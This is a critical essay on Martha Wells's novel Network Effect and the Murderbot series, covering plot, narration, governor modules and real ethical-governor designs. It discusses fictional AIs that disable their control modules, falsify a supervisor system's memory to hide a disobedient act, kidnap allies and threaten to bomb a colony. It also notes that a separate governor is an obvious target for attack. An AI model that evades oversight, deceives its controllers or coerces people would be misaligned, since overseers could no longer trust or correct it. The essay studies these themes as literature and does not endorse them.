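# Martha Wells's Network Effect and Murderbot as a portrait of AI autonomy

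## The novel, its world and its narrator

*Network Effect* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Martha Wells, published by Tordotcom on 5 May 2020. It is the first full-length novel in her series The Murderbot Diaries, following four novellas. The narrator, which calls itself Murderbot, is a security guard, part machine and part human tissue, that a company built, owned and rented out to clients. By the start of the first book, it has secretly disabled the device that made it obey. It prefers watching serials to guarding people.

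The novel won the three best-known American awards in its field in 2021. SFWA, the association of science fiction and fantasy writers, gave it the Nebula Award for Best Novel in the round for 2020 releases. Locus (2021), the field's trade magazine, named it the year's best science fiction novel on 26 June. It won the Hugo Award for Best Novel on 18 December, and the Hugo Awards' *2021 Hugo Awards Announced* (2021) also lists The Murderbot Diaries as the winner for Best Series.

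### Setting

In Wells's future, people travel between star systems through wormholes and live on planets, stations and ships. Those who can afford it connect to the "feed", a wireless network that carries messages, data and entertainment. Some connect through a device they wear, and others, called augmented humans, use implants.

A construct is a manufactured being that combines machine parts with cloned human tissue, including neural tissue. Companies build SecUnits to guard clients, CombatUnits to fight, and ComfortUnits to provide sex and company. Each contains a governor module, which enforces orders, and people call a construct "rogue" once its module no longer works. Bots are machine intelligences with no organic parts. They range from simple haulers to the minds of starships, and the most powerful one Murderbot has met runs a research vessel named *Perihelion*. Murderbot calls this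 bot ART, for Asshole Research Transport.

Neither "android" nor "cyborg" describes a SecUnit well. As the study guide SuperSummary's *Network Effect* points out, an android is a machine in human shape and a cyborg is a human with machine parts added later. Murderbot has human parts but was never a human. Physically, a construct is still close to an augmented human, and Murderbot can pass for one in public after ART makes some changes to its body in the second novella. The legal difference is far greater, because in much of inhabited space an augmented human can sign a contract, while a SecUnit is company equipment.

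That part of space is the Corporation Rim, where companies rule and usually only other companies can restrain them. Constructs are property there, and many humans are not much freer. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wells, Martha* describes debt slavery as an accepted fact of this world, one of the "harsh background realities" behind a light-toned narrative. A company may settle a planet with indentured labourers and abandon them when the business fails. Decades later, another company may claim the planet and the labour of anyone still living there. The plot of *Network Effect* centres on such a colony.

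Preservation, where Murderbot's human friends live, also began as an abandoned colony. Its people survived, set up an egalitarian society outside the Rim, and now allow a construct to live among them without an owner. But in *Fugitive Telemetry*, a novella published in 2021 and set before *Network Effect*, the station's security officers tolerate Murderbot only on certain conditions, including that it stay out of their private systems. Under Rim law, though, Murderbot still belongs to Dr. Mensah, the Preservation leader who bought it to free it. Her friends keep up this fiction when they travel because an unowned SecUnit would be in danger. Mensah's teenage daughter Amena is horrified to learn of it. In *Liz Bourke & Adrienne Martini Review Network Effect by Martha Wells* (Locus, June 2020), Bourke sees a purpose in pairing Amena with Murderbot, because Murderbot stopped being shocked by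 the Rim long ago and Amena's reactions show the reader how bad it is.

### The earlier novellas

In *All Systems Red* (2017) Murderbot guards a survey team from Preservation, led by Mensah, on a planet where a rival company called GrayCris is trying to kill them. The team discovers that its SecUnit is rogue, decides to trust it, and survives with its help. Mensah then buys it and offers it a home, but it slips away on a cargo ship because it does not want even a kind person to make its decisions. In *Artificial Condition* (2018) it returns to a mining station where it once took part in a massacre of 57 people. It meets ART on the way, and it learns that malware from a competing mine had made all the station's SecUnits go berserk. In *Rogue Protocol* (2018) it gathers evidence against GrayCris and watches Miki, a bot whose humans treat it as a friend, die defending them. In *Exit Strategy*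 (2018), which closes the sequence, Murderbot nearly destroys its own mind rescuing Mensah from kidnappers, and wakes among people who offer it shelter and work and leave the choice to it.

### Plot of *Network Effect*

At Mensah's request, Murderbot is providing security for a research trip to an ocean world. Three of its old clients, Arada, Overse and Ratthi, are also on the trip, along with Amena and her uncle Thiago, who distrusts Murderbot. After a fight with local raiders, the team heads home, but an unidentified ship attacks them close to Preservation. Most of the humans get away in an escape pod, but the attacker pulls in Murderbot and Amena, who are adrift in space suits, and heads for a wormhole.

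The ship turns out to be *Perihelion*. Grey-skinned strangers with implants control it, and ART, the mind that should be running it, is missing. The strangers boast that they have deleted it. Murderbot kills several of them in a rage, then secures part of the ship for Amena and two captives from a corporation called Barish-Estranza. One of the captives is killed by a hidden implant, triggered by remote signal. The escape pod has come through the wormhole with the ship, and its passengers get aboard while Murderbot fights its way to the bridge. There Murderbot finds a hidden backup and restores ART. Its relief ends when ART admits that it sent the attackers after Murderbot.

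ART's human crew is missing, and the Preservation group agrees to help find them in return for safe passage home. The trail leads to a colony founded by a company that has since collapsed. The corporation Barish-Estranza had come to claim the colony, but before it could, its people ran into colonists altered by alien remnants. These are materials left behind by vanished alien species, and they can infect both people and machines. SuperSummary describes a tense bargain aboard the corporation's supply ship, then a search of a deserted orbital dock and a descent to the surface in a maintenance capsule. On the planet, the colonists have split into factions based on how badly the contamination has affected them, and something like a hive mind seems to direct the worst cases.

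Murderbot helps get the last of ART's crew out but is captured by the enemy. ART turns its weapons on the colony and demands its friend back. Murderbot is rescued by the humans, a software copy of itself that has been loose in the enemy's systems, and another SecUnit, the newly free Three. At the end, ART invites Murderbot to join its next mission, and Murderbot considers the offer.

### The narrator

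Murderbot narrates almost all of the novel in the first person, so the reader can see its thoughts, while the other characters must judge its mind by its behaviour.

Wells sets up the difference in the first pages, which Macmillan has published as an extract. Thiago is standing on an open deck, trying to reason with armed raiders. He has already given Murderbot a look that it interprets as "It just wants an excuse to kill someone." He has some grounds for this, since Murderbot is considering driving its small drones through the raiders' faces so it can get back to its serials quickly. But the reader also learns why it holds off: Arada would look sad, Thiago would be angry, and killing the visible raiders might set off the ones it cannot see. A raider has also already shot Murderbot, because it pulled Thiago out of the way. Murderbot is not the killer Thiago suspects, but it isn't gentle either.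 When it boards the raiders' boat, it chokes a woman unconscious and breaks her arm so that she will have "something else to worry about" if she wakes.

Afterwards Thiago asks Murderbot whether it killed anyone, and it replies that it has reported to its supervisor. A reader who has just followed its efforts to avoid killing will take this as wounded pride. It must sound like evasion to Thiago, who can observe nothing that would correct that impression.

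SuperSummary recounts a later scene in which the same thing happens on a larger scale. Thiago thanks Murderbot for saving the group, then accuses it of having a hold over Mensah, who has been withdrawing from leadership since it came into her life. He is right that she is withdrawing and that Murderbot has influenced her, but he misjudges the purpose of that influence. Murderbot shows him security footage of an attack on Mensah that the authorities had kept quiet, and explains that she is stepping back to get treatment for trauma, which it had pressed her to do. It had agreed to join the survey only if she would begin the treatment.

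Murderbot is an unreliable narrator of its own motives. It says it cares about Thiago's opinion only because his marriage connects him to Mensah's family. When ART seems to be gone, it insists on tactics and repairs until Amena asks why it is upset, and then it shouts, "My friend is dead!" About fifty pages later, once ART is back and has confessed, Ratthi calls the two of them friends, and Murderbot corrects him by calling the relationship "mutual administrative assistance". Murderbot is angry by then, and its anger is easier to explain if ART really was its friend. A Publishers Weekly review quoted by Tor Publishing Group describes Murderbot's "gloriously candid, frequently confused assessments", and both adjectives are right. Murderbot is candid about what it did and noticed, down to the percentage at which its body is performing, and confused mostly about why it acted.

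Murderbot's narration leaves no doubt that it has an inner life, since Wells has made that the premise of the book. But readers must often compare its words with its conduct, as Ratthi and Amena do, to find out what it wants. Its grasp of events is not always reliable either. It wonders whether its memory is failing when it recognises the ship that has captured it, and in the sequel, *System Collapse* (2023), it blanks out an episode with the word "redacted".

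Murderbot narrates in a chatty, profane voice, constantly interrupting itself in brackets. SuperSummary describes a "clipped, procedural syntax" left over from the commands Murderbot once had to follow. That fits a phrase like "my uneaten client stat is high" better than it fits the long, grumbling digressions around it ("I'm a murderbot, I don't give a crap about boats"). The voice seems more like a mix of security jargon and habits that anyone might pick up from watching too much television. In *Murderbot Makes A Triumphant (And Cranky) Return In 'Network Effect'*, an NPR review carried by Michigan Public, the reviewer admired how Wells slows down events that take a machine fractions of a second so that a human can follow them. The reviewer also notes that Murderbot takes on no gender as its personality develops, which is why the books call it "it", a pronoun they don't use as an insult.

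Wells also departs from the single viewpoint of the novellas. Short passages headed HelpMe.file interrupt the main story. They come from conversations between Murderbot and Dr. Bharadwaj, a member of Mensah's original team who is making a documentary, and they include a scene the earlier books had skipped, in which assassins attack Mensah in Preservation's council chambers. Their intended reader becomes clear only late in the book, when the copy of Murderbot sends the file to Three to win its trust. The critic Alex Brown, in Reactor's *Martha Wells Book Club* (2025), connects this device with the first novella, which was in effect a letter to Mensah. The copy and Three also narrate parts of the story. Three is a SecUnit with much the same history of service as Murderbot, but its narration is stiff and literal and sounds nothing like Murderbot's. When Ratthi greets it with a wave and a promise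 not to hurt it, Three can only record that it has no protocol for this.

### Reception and later works

Reviewers liked the novel, and most praised its narrator more than its plot. NPR's critic compared the novellas to a television miniseries and the novel to "the feature-length movie with the bigger budget and scope", and thought the story would be fairly basic without Murderbot's point of view. Bourke called the book a "perfectly paced space opera adventure novel" in which Murderbot "continues to grow as a person". Reviewers disagreed mainly about whether newcomers could start with *Network Effect*. The New York Times Book Review, which Wells's agent quotes in *Network Effect by Martha Wells* (2020), said it more than succeeds as an entry point. Bourke advised starting with *All Systems Red*, and her fellow reviewer Adrienne Martini, who had missed one or two of the novellas, said she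 got lost whenever the plot touched on Murderbot's past.

In the eighth and latest book, *Platform Decay*, published in May 2026, Murderbot sets out with Three's help to bring members of Mensah's family out of Barish-Estranza territory. Apple TV+ released *Murderbot*, a series based on *All Systems Red* with Alexander Skarsgård in the title role, in May 2025, and renewed it that July, as Ryan (2025) reported in *Murderbot Season 2 Is Coming*. The second season was in production by August 2026, and Eddy (2026), in *The Cast of 'Murderbot' Season 2 Is Ridiculously Stacked*, expects it to follow *Artificial Condition*. The series would then still be some way from the events of *Network Effect*.

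## The disabled governor module: what Murderbot is freed from and what it does next

The governor module in a construct passes on orders, monitors whether the construct follows them, and punishes disobedience by causing pain, immobilising the construct or killing it. Murderbot compares the pain to "being shot by a high-grade energy weapon, only from the inside out" (quoted in Eason, 2023, *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism*). Bots have no governor module because their programming already controls them. The companies worry about the human tissue in constructs, and Murderbot says the module is supposed to "squash" impulses from its organic parts.

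In *Enforcing Machine Ethics* (2021), the literary scholar Will Slocombe and the computer scientist Louise Dennis piece together the module's rules from remarks scattered through the series. They report that a SecUnit must speak respectfully to its clients and may not hack other systems unless a human directs it to. It must also stay within a hundred metres of at least one client, or the module will "fry" it. In *Network Effect*, Murderbot explains that dead clients don't count, because otherwise a SecUnit could kill one and carry the body around. It then admits that this wouldn't really work, since even a governor module could figure that out. So the module can take some account of context, though less than the HubSystem, the central computer that runs a work site.

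GrayCris, the enemy in the first novella, uses constructs to commit murder, and their governor modules don't prevent it. Slocombe and Dennis conclude that the module imposes one party's rules on another and need not contain any general ethics.

### Four years in hiding

Murderbot disabled its module about four years, or 35,000 hours, before *All Systems Red* begins. It says it could have become a mass murderer, but it discovered the entertainment channels and has since consumed almost 35,000 hours of serials, films, books and music. It has also kept doing its job. In the opening scene, which BingeBooks carries as an extract, a huge creature bursts out of the ground and seizes Dr. Bharadwaj. Murderbot drags her out of the creature's mouth, shoves itself in and fires down the throat. The module is still sending commands, but Murderbot ignores them because it is busy carrying her and coaxing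 her terrified colleague up the side of a crater.

When the rescue craft lands, Murderbot waits for permission to board, with a bleeding woman in its arms, because SecUnits aren't allowed to ride with humans. Its disabled governor module can no longer force it to obey, but if anyone found out, the company would destroy its organic parts and cut up the rest. Amritesh, reviewing the television series for Strange Horizons, distinguishes hacked freedom, which its holder must defend at every moment, from granted freedom, which everyone assumes.

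Some readers know this kind of pretence from their own lives. Anderson (2024) compares the governor module to autistic masking, the effort of hiding autistic traits from other people. In *Life Lessons From a Murderbot*, DeNiro (2023), writing as a trans woman, sees in the first novella the gap between what a person wants and what others expect them to want. In both readings, as in the novella, disabling the module leaves problems unresolved. Near the end of the novella, Murderbot calls itself "one whole confused entity" with no idea what it wants to do.

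### Where a module could intervene

Slocombe and Dennis then ask how such a device might work. It could allow only the actions on a permitted list, or it could block only those on a prohibited list. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from 1942, work by prohibition, because his robots may do anything they are capable of unless it conflicts with a law. Wells's module seems to work mainly by prohibition too, since constructs in the novels sometimes act on their own initiative when they have no orders.

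A designer must also decide where to put the module. It could sit before decision-making and filter the options, so that the construct deliberates only about what is allowed. Or it could sit beside decision-making and work more like a conscience, approving or vetoing each action the construct proposes. The second design takes less computing but makes the module a separate part. Removing a module that sits before decision-making would leave the construct unable to think. Murderbot thinks perfectly well without its module, so Wells's device must sit beside decision-making.

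Finally, Slocombe and Dennis distinguish between conceiving of an action, desiring it and performing it. An AI conceives of an action when the action is one possible solution to a problem, and desires it when it is the preferred solution. A governor module could intervene at any of these three stages.

The difference matters in "Compulsory", a short story WIRED published online in December 2018. Murderbot, already secretly free, is guarding a mine. According to the fan-run Murderbot Wiki, its duties are to prevent theft, violence against managers and any fighting that would reduce productivity. When a miner, Sekai, is knocked off a platform into a shaft, HubSystem orders Murderbot to stay where it is because a safety bot is on the way. The bot is 200 metres above them and will arrive too late to save her, in time only to collect "the smoldering lump formerly known as Sekai". Murderbot jumps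 in and saves her, then alters HubSystem's memory so that HubSystem appears to have ordered the rescue.

If Murderbot's module had still been working, Sekai would have died, but Murderbot's experience would have depended on what the module controlled. If it controlled what Murderbot could conceive of, jumping would never have occurred to Murderbot, and it would have watched Sekai fall without seeing anything to decide. If the module controlled desire, Murderbot would have thought of jumping and preferred to stay, perhaps with no sense that anything had constrained it. If the module controlled only performance, Murderbot would have wanted to save her and been unable to. Murderbot would have known what the module had done to it only in this last case.

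Wells's module appears to be of this last kind. In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot meets a ComfortUnit with a working module, sent to negotiate by its owner, Tlacey. The ComfortUnit suggests killing all the humans. Murderbot suspects that Tlacey told it to say this but thinks its hatred is real, and asks whether Tlacey knows that it wants to kill her. "She knows", it replies. Tlacey isn't worried, because the module stops the ComfortUnit from acting on the wish. But the module doesn't stop it from slipping Murderbot a hidden plea for help, which could also lead to her death. The module restricts speech even less, since a SecUnit can be rude to a client and take the punishment afterwards.

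Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and it overrides the duty to obey, so one of his robots in the mine would have had to go after Sekai. The governor module puts the order first. Murderbot offers no principle for the rescue. It says that after having 93 percent of its behaviour controlled, it sometimes does things without being sure why. Slocombe and Dennis read the rescue as a choice that Murderbot made without recognising it as one.

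### Ganaka Pit

Murderbot's worst act, the massacre at the Ganaka Pit mining station, happened while its module was in force, some time before it freed itself. The company purged its memory and put it back to work, but a purge doesn't affect organic tissue, and the images "hung around like ghosts", as Murderbot says in *Exit Strategy*. It returns to the site in *Artificial Condition* because it can't tell whether it malfunctioned and killed people or disabled its module in order to kill them. ART points out that Murderbot has skipped some earlier questions, such as whether an outside influence was to blame and who benefited.

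A competing mine had sabotaged the site with malware meant only to shut down the hauler bots for a while, so that its own shipment would reach the cargo transport first. The malware spread to the security system and from there to every SecUnit, bot and drone on the site, and the machines attacked the humans and one another. The malware had passed through four ComfortUnits without harming them. They tried to reset the security system without orders to do so, and died in the attempt.

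People do not usually blame someone for movements they could not control, and by this account Murderbot controlled nothing. Slocombe and Dennis say that it killed but was not culpable. It would be a mistake to blame Murderbot for not acting as bravely as the ComfortUnits, since they still had the use of their minds. The saboteurs, who caused the massacre while apparently trying to cause a delay, deserve more of the blame.

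Murderbot's escape was also an attempt to prevent more killing. It disabled its governor module after it had killed and the company had installed a new module, "so that it wouldn't happen again". It had concluded that the danger came from other people's control over its body. A guard in *Exit Strategy* takes the opposite view when he explains that rogues are called rogues because they have no controller. But governor modules did not save anyone at Ganaka Pit, where every SecUnit had one.

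### Ethical governors in real machines

Machine ethics, the study of how to make computers take moral considerations into account, has a device with a similar name and a better purpose. An ethical governor is a separate component that checks a system's proposed actions and can veto them. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) credits the first to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed it for autonomous weapons. When the targeting system proposes a lethal action, the governor gathers evidence about the situation and compares it with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoes any action that would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet. Otherwise it looks for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage. The case studies supplied the facts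 in advance, and Arkin's group acknowledged that it was assuming accurate identification of targets "despite the fog of war".

Alan Winfield's group in Bristol had its robots predict the consequences of each available action by simulating it, along with the likely movements of nearby people. If every action leaves the human equally safe, the robot can choose any safe action. Otherwise, it must take the action with the least unsafe outcome for the human, even if that means abandoning its task to head off someone walking towards a hazard. The group did not claim that the robot was ethical in any formal sense.

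In Sekai's mine the two designs would behave differently. Under Winfield's rule the robot would have to jump if its simulation showed that jumping gave her a better chance, whatever HubSystem ordered. A governor that could only veto might reject standing still, if someone had written in a duty to rescue, but the rest of the system would have to propose jumping. Slocombe and Dennis describe later designs meant to fill this gap. In one, by Bremner and colleagues, the governor can reject all the options and make the system search for more.

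Keeping the governor separate lets engineers make it simple enough to check, even though the rest of the system may be too complex to analyse. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield proved that their agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical one. The proof covers only what the agent knows, so it cannot guarantee that the agent has correctly recognised a human or predicted a fall.

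The same separation creates a weakness, a point Slocombe and Dennis take from a 2018 paper by Vanderelst and Winfield. If one easily understood component makes all the ethical decisions, it is a single point of failure and an obvious target for attack. Murderbot's escape is a fictional example, since disabling one part completely ends the company's control over it. Building ethics into all of a machine's thinking would avoid that but make the ethics harder to inspect. Murderbot still behaves well without its module because its concern for people never came from the module. A robot that got all its restraint from a governor would have none left if the governor were disabled.

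Slocombe and Dennis were writing about robots with explicit rules, before chatbots based on large language models were widely used. Work on such governors continues. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines learned estimates of risk with symbolic rules to control robot arms. In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) object that governors judge single actions or short plans, while a series of acceptable steps can have an unacceptable result. They propose a filter that reduces violations while changing each action as little as possible, and keeps a running total of violations called "mechanical guilt".

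### What Murderbot wants

Wells wrote in an essay for the New Scientist Book Club that she tried to imagine what a machine intelligence would want, as opposed to what humans think it would want. Humans in her books expect an ungoverned SecUnit to go on a killing rampage. She attributes this expectation to guilt, because they know they would want revenge if anyone treated them the way they treat SecUnits. She traces the question back to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot" and which she reads as an attack on slavery. She complains that many later stories use the machines' revolt to justify having enslaved them.

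Her account of Murderbot's first free hours is much quieter. Murderbot has never made its own decisions and does not know where it could go without someone hunting it down. So it searches the feed, finds the serials and chooses comfort over a rampage. The serials give it a context for human behaviour and its own emotions that its work could not. On contracts at mining colonies, it had seen humans only when they were frightened, trapped and hurting one another.

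In *Do Androids Dream of Sanctuary Moon?*, a guest post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, the philosopher Amy Kind (2022) discusses the same habit. She observes that fictional machines often have hobbies: Data in *Star Trek* paints, and HAL in *2001* plays chess. Binge-watching is odder, and Murderbot's clients cannot believe it. When one of them finds that it has downloaded 700 hours of media since they landed, he decides that the files must be hiding something. The serials calm Murderbot, give it ideas for handling a crisis and let it have emotions about people who aren't real. In *Exit Strategy*, Mensah asks why it likes *The Rise and Fall of Sanctuary Moon* so much, and it replies, "It made me feel like a person." The show kept it company without making it interact with anyone. Kind asks why an AI would binge-watch and answers, "Why wouldn't it?" She thinks that humans watch television for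 much the same reasons as Murderbot.

A reader objected in the comments that if a story assumes a conscious machine with a human-like inner life, it is hardly surprising that the machine has human-like tastes. The objection is right about what the story can prove. Kind has explained why a being that is lonely and frightened of company would love a serial, but not whether a machine would ever be lonely. Wells concedes that there is "no real way to know" what a machine would want. Kind makes a more modest claim for fiction, that small questions, such as what an AI would do in its free time, reveal assumptions that people bring to the large ones about consciousness and emotion.

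Television does not satisfy Murderbot for long. In *Artificial Condition*, it decides it can't spend the rest of its life alone on cargo ships watching media, however attractive that sounds, and it wants to know what happened at Ganaka Pit. In *Exit Strategy*, it buys clothes for the first time and is surprised to like them. "Maybe because I'd picked them myself", it thinks.

### Whether a freed construct is safe

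Even if Wells is right that guilt makes people expect a rampage, their prediction can still be correct. Tlacey's ComfortUnit does want to kill her. Murderbot frees it anyway, out of gratitude to the four ComfortUnits at Ganaka Pit, and asks only that it not hurt anyone on the station, a request Murderbot cannot enforce. Slocombe and Dennis call the reasoning illogical, since the courage of four ComfortUnits doesn't show what another intends. Any argument from Murderbot to freed machines in general has the same problem, because Murderbot is a single case, it is partly human, and its author decided how it would turn out.

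Murderbot's clients could not read its thoughts, and for four years they lived beside an armed construct without knowing that nobody controlled it. "Compulsory" opens with Murderbot remarking that it can always kill the humans after the next series ends. Readers can take this as a joke, but a client who found the line in a log would have good reason to run. In *All Systems Red* Gurathin, the most suspicious member of Mensah's team, says that he does think of Murderbot as a person, "An angry, heavily armed person who has no reason to trust us," and his description seems accurate.

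The team trusts Murderbot because they have seen how it behaves. In the television version, as Theme Ontology's *Rogue War Tracker Infinite* summarises it, Gurathin discovers the disabled module, and Mensah still trusts Murderbot because of what it has done to protect them. Its four uneventful years show little, since a SecUnit in hiding would do its job quietly whether or not it wished its clients well. The rescues are better evidence. Murderbot could have safely stayed put, but it risked exposure to save Sekai, a stranger who had said that SecUnits gave her the creeps. But it had to disguise that rescue as obedience, so nobody could count it in its favour at the time.

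In Wells's short story *Home* (2021), set just after *Exit Strategy*, the argument reaches Preservation's government. Ephraim, a councillor and a friend of Mensah's, accepts that Murderbot is a person but asks whether Mensah can separate that person from the purpose it was made for. "The person separated itself", she replies. She knows it could be very dangerous but thinks her opponents have no evidence that it would do harm. Bharadwaj, who is planning her documentary about constructs, warns against glossing over the danger and calls SecUnits "every bit as dangerous as humans". Mensah first thinks that humans can't fire energy weapons from their arms or hack an entire station, then that they hire or enslave someone to do it for them. This is a good argument against governor modules, which leave a SecUnit's weapons in place and give the owner control of them. Because it is weaker support for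 trusting any particular SecUnit, Mensah has to rely on what she knows of Murderbot.

Murderbot does not make her case easier by acting harmless. During these conversations it sends her requisition forms for increasingly improbable weapons, including an enormous gunship, through a system it is not supposed to be able to use. She understands the joke, and also that it is refusing to pretend to be something it isn't. When she asks whether it really wants anything on the forms, it asks for small surveillance drones, and she says she will see what she can do. It has drones by the time *Network Effect* opens.

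## The ship, the copy and the other SecUnit: consent and friendship

Mensah asks Murderbot what it wants. ART, its closest machine friend, has it kidnapped.

### ART's plan

The grey-skinned colonists, whom Murderbot calls Targets, had captured ART's crew and infected ART's systems. ART then sent them after Murderbot. They thought they were collecting a weapon, and when they catch Amena they demand that she hand it over. ART had worked out that this weapon, Murderbot, could defeat them.

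ART also prepared for its own deletion. According to SuperSummary, ART hid a backup in the food-production archives and left Murderbot a video clip labelled "Eden" that would unlock it. The backup came with one line, "In case of emergency, run", which Murderbot understood to mean that it should run the code. ART could do nothing once deleted, so it relied on Murderbot to win the fight, find the backup and want to restore it. Alex Brown concludes in Reactor that ART chose Murderbot because it trusts Murderbot "more than anything else in the universe", not because Murderbot is a useful tool.

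But with this plan, as Bourke puts it, ART "endangered Murderbot's humans in order to try to protect its own". The Targets fired a missile into the research facility's drive housing. A collapsed bench pinned Amena's leg, and Murderbot got her out moments before the hatch blew.

The Targets held ART's ship and crew, so ART probably had no safe way to ask Murderbot first. It could reasonably have guessed that Murderbot would agree to come, since Murderbot helps find the crew even while furious. But it had no reason to think Murderbot would agree to bring Amena. So the best defence of the plan, that Murderbot would have said yes, applies only to the danger to Murderbot.

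SuperSummary compares ART to the corporations it opposes, because ART treats coercion as an unfortunate necessity. The comparison also fits the bargain over safe passage. The humans might have helped find ART's crew anyway, but they had few other ways of getting home, so they were in a poor position to refuse.

### The quarrel and its repair

Murderbot storms out, shuts itself in a restroom and refuses to speak to anyone until Ratthi and Amena coax it out with its repaired jacket. It then accuses ART of lying about a distress call, ART demands an apology, and the two shout at each other until Arada interrupts and assigns jobs. A 2024 review at Cannonball Read, a reader-review site, mentions one of the humans muttering that anyone who thinks machine intelligences have no emotions should be in the room.

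They begin to reconcile by working together. Murderbot asks, "Do you want the fucking help or not?", and ART sends it a flood of system logs, which show that someone has removed parts of ART's memory and altered others. When Amena asks ART in private whether it is all right, it admits that it isn't. Soon afterwards, on their private channel, Murderbot apologises for calling ART a fucker, and ART apologises for "kidnapping you and causing potential collateral damage to your clients". While the humans sleep, the two write code together with a serial playing.

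SuperSummary sees the apologies as a repair "through logic rather than sentiment". They are dry, but ART does name both things it did wrong. The two offences are not equally serious, and ART makes this apology only to Murderbot, although Amena and the others were in as much danger.

The reconciliation takes fewer than fifty pages. Wells makes it easier by letting ART's gamble succeed and all of Murderbot's humans survive. A review at Kara.Reviews praises the character development but complains that the villains aren't menacing enough and that readers know Murderbot will always get repaired. That lack of menace also makes ART easier to forgive. If Amena had died in the attack, an apology for "potential collateral damage" would have been grotesque.

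Critics generally read Murderbot's anger as a sign of how much ART matters to it. A 2026 review at Cannonball Read argues that only someone who means a great deal to you can hurt you this badly, and calls the result a romance plot. Brown prefers "queerplatonic", meaning a committed bond that is neither a romance nor an ordinary friendship. Kara.Reviews suggests the same word but advises caution, because fiction has a history of portraying asexual and agender people as robots. Ratthi's simpler explanation, in the novel, is that ART and Murderbot have both learned how to have relationships with humans, but neither is sure how to have one with the other.

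### The threat to the colony

When ART learns that the enemy has captured Murderbot, it proposes to hold the colony hostage until it gets Murderbot back. The Targets had taken ART's own crew captive, so ART knows what this is like. Many of the colonists are themselves victims of the contamination.

The humans object, and after a heated argument ART agrees to a rescue led by Three, the SecUnit that 2.0 has just helped to free. But according to SuperSummary, ART still sets off massive explosions in the colony and threatens more, which persuades the colonists to negotiate. Overse, Thiago and ART's crew member Iris draw out the talks while Three slips inside. Murderbot later learns that the explosions came from "Plan A01", which was to bomb the colony.

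Wells returned to this side of ART in *Rapport* (2025), a short story set soon after *Artificial Condition*. ART's crew, who call it Peri, are taking some researchers to a station that one corporation has just seized from another. When the researchers' leader wonders aloud whether they can avoid going through the station, ART plays an animation of how to break it into pieces, with an estimated casualty rate of 47 percent. Seth, the captain, says they are not blowing up the station, but ART keeps the animation running until his daughter, Iris, privately tells it to stop before it upsets "Dad and Dad".

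ART may only be trying to frighten the newcomers, since it says that people who can't cope with it can't face hostile corporations. The crew are used to ART and treat the display as bad manners. Iris has long thought of ART as a precocious sibling, but she also believes that it can't act on impulse, however angry it gets. If she is right, ART threatened the colony only after considering what Murderbot was worth to it and what it was prepared to do to strangers.

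Murderbot is stunned into silence when it watches the footage of its rescue and sees how many people came for it. A colonist near one of the explosions would have seen the rescue differently, because ART's love for its friends does not make it safe for anyone else and may make it more dangerous to them.

ART has no governor module. It holds back in both stories because it listens to certain people, but this restraint works only when they are present. ART arranged the kidnapping after the Targets had taken the crew who usually argue with it. In the later crisis, other humans argue with it instead, but their objections alone would have left Murderbot in enemy hands. Three helps settle the argument by pointing out that SecUnits are made for stealth retrieval.

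### Murderbot 2.0

While writing code together, Murderbot and ART conclude that they need a way to attack the enemy's systems. ART admits that it can't build killware (software made to attack other software) that adapts as it goes, but a copy of Murderbot could adapt. ART thinks using a copy is a terrible idea, but it helps make one.

Amena, appalled, tells Murderbot that it and ART are "making a baby" just to send it off to be killed or deleted. Murderbot replies, "It's not a baby, it's a copy of me, made with code." Amena points out that Murderbot and ART are also made of code. Doris V. Sutherland, in Women Write About Comics' *2021 Hugo Award Review*, describes the debate as being about whether Murderbot is sending its own baby on a suicide mission.

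The copy can't take part in this debate because it doesn't exist yet. When it wakes in a quarantined part of ART's systems, ART asks whether it knows what it is, and it answers that it is Murderbot 2.0. ART anxiously asks about its directive. "I'm not actually a human baby, ART, I remember the fucking directive," the copy says, adding that it helped write it.

2.0 therefore regards the original's decision as its own. This is a good reason to reject Amena's comparison, since a child isn't born remembering why its parents had it. The original also knew far more about what its copy would want than any parent could know about a child. If anyone can consent for someone else in advance, a person about to be copied has a strong claim to do so for the copy.

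But Murderbot was agreeing to a risk that 2.0 would bear. They had the same memories until the copying, but after that one could be deleted while the other lived on. In Women Write About Comics' *Murderbot Doesn't Love Parenting. Murderbot Just Wants to Watch Its Shows*, Emily Lauer observes that 2.0 inherits Murderbot's intelligence but not its body, its sense of privacy or its hang-ups about names and identity. Murderbot and ART had chosen what went into 2.0. When makers design a mind for a job, its agreement to do that job is weaker evidence of consent than it looks, because a company could build a SecUnit that was glad to guard mines.

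2.0's later actions are better evidence. Its mission is aboard a Barish-Estranza ship that the Targets have captured. After getting the prisoners away, it follows an enemy signal down to the planet, where the original Murderbot is a captive. By then it has rewritten its instructions ("I wrote a new directive"), which a SecUnit with a working governor module could not have done. The alien contamination has infected Murderbot, and the two of them trigger a purge that destroys 2.0. It dies on a mission it gave itself, but this doesn't settle whether Murderbot and ART had the right to send it on the first one, from which it might not have returned.

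Afterwards, Murderbot and ART finish watching a serial together and agree that "2.0 was a person". Murderbot had dismissed Amena's objection by calling 2.0 a copy, but it now accepts that a copy can be a person. SuperSummary suggests that this is as close as Murderbot comes in the novel to calling itself a person. A reader commenting at Reactor notes that Murderbot, which has repeatedly risked its life to save Mensah and the others, now learns how it feels to be saved.

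### The offer to Three

On the captured ship, 2.0 finds seven unconscious humans, three of them from ART's crew, and an immobilised SecUnit. Barish-Estranza had brought three SecUnits on the ship. Murderbot has already found one dead on the orbital dock, where its governor module killed it after a client ordered it to stand down and left it behind.

2.0 identifies itself to the surviving SecUnit as rogue and says what it has come to do. Then it sends HelpMe.file, the record of Murderbot's conversations with Bharadwaj. In a message at the end, 2.0 explains why: "I want you to know what I am and what I can do." It promises to help the SecUnit if the SecUnit helps it. The last sentence of the message introduces the code that disables a governor module.

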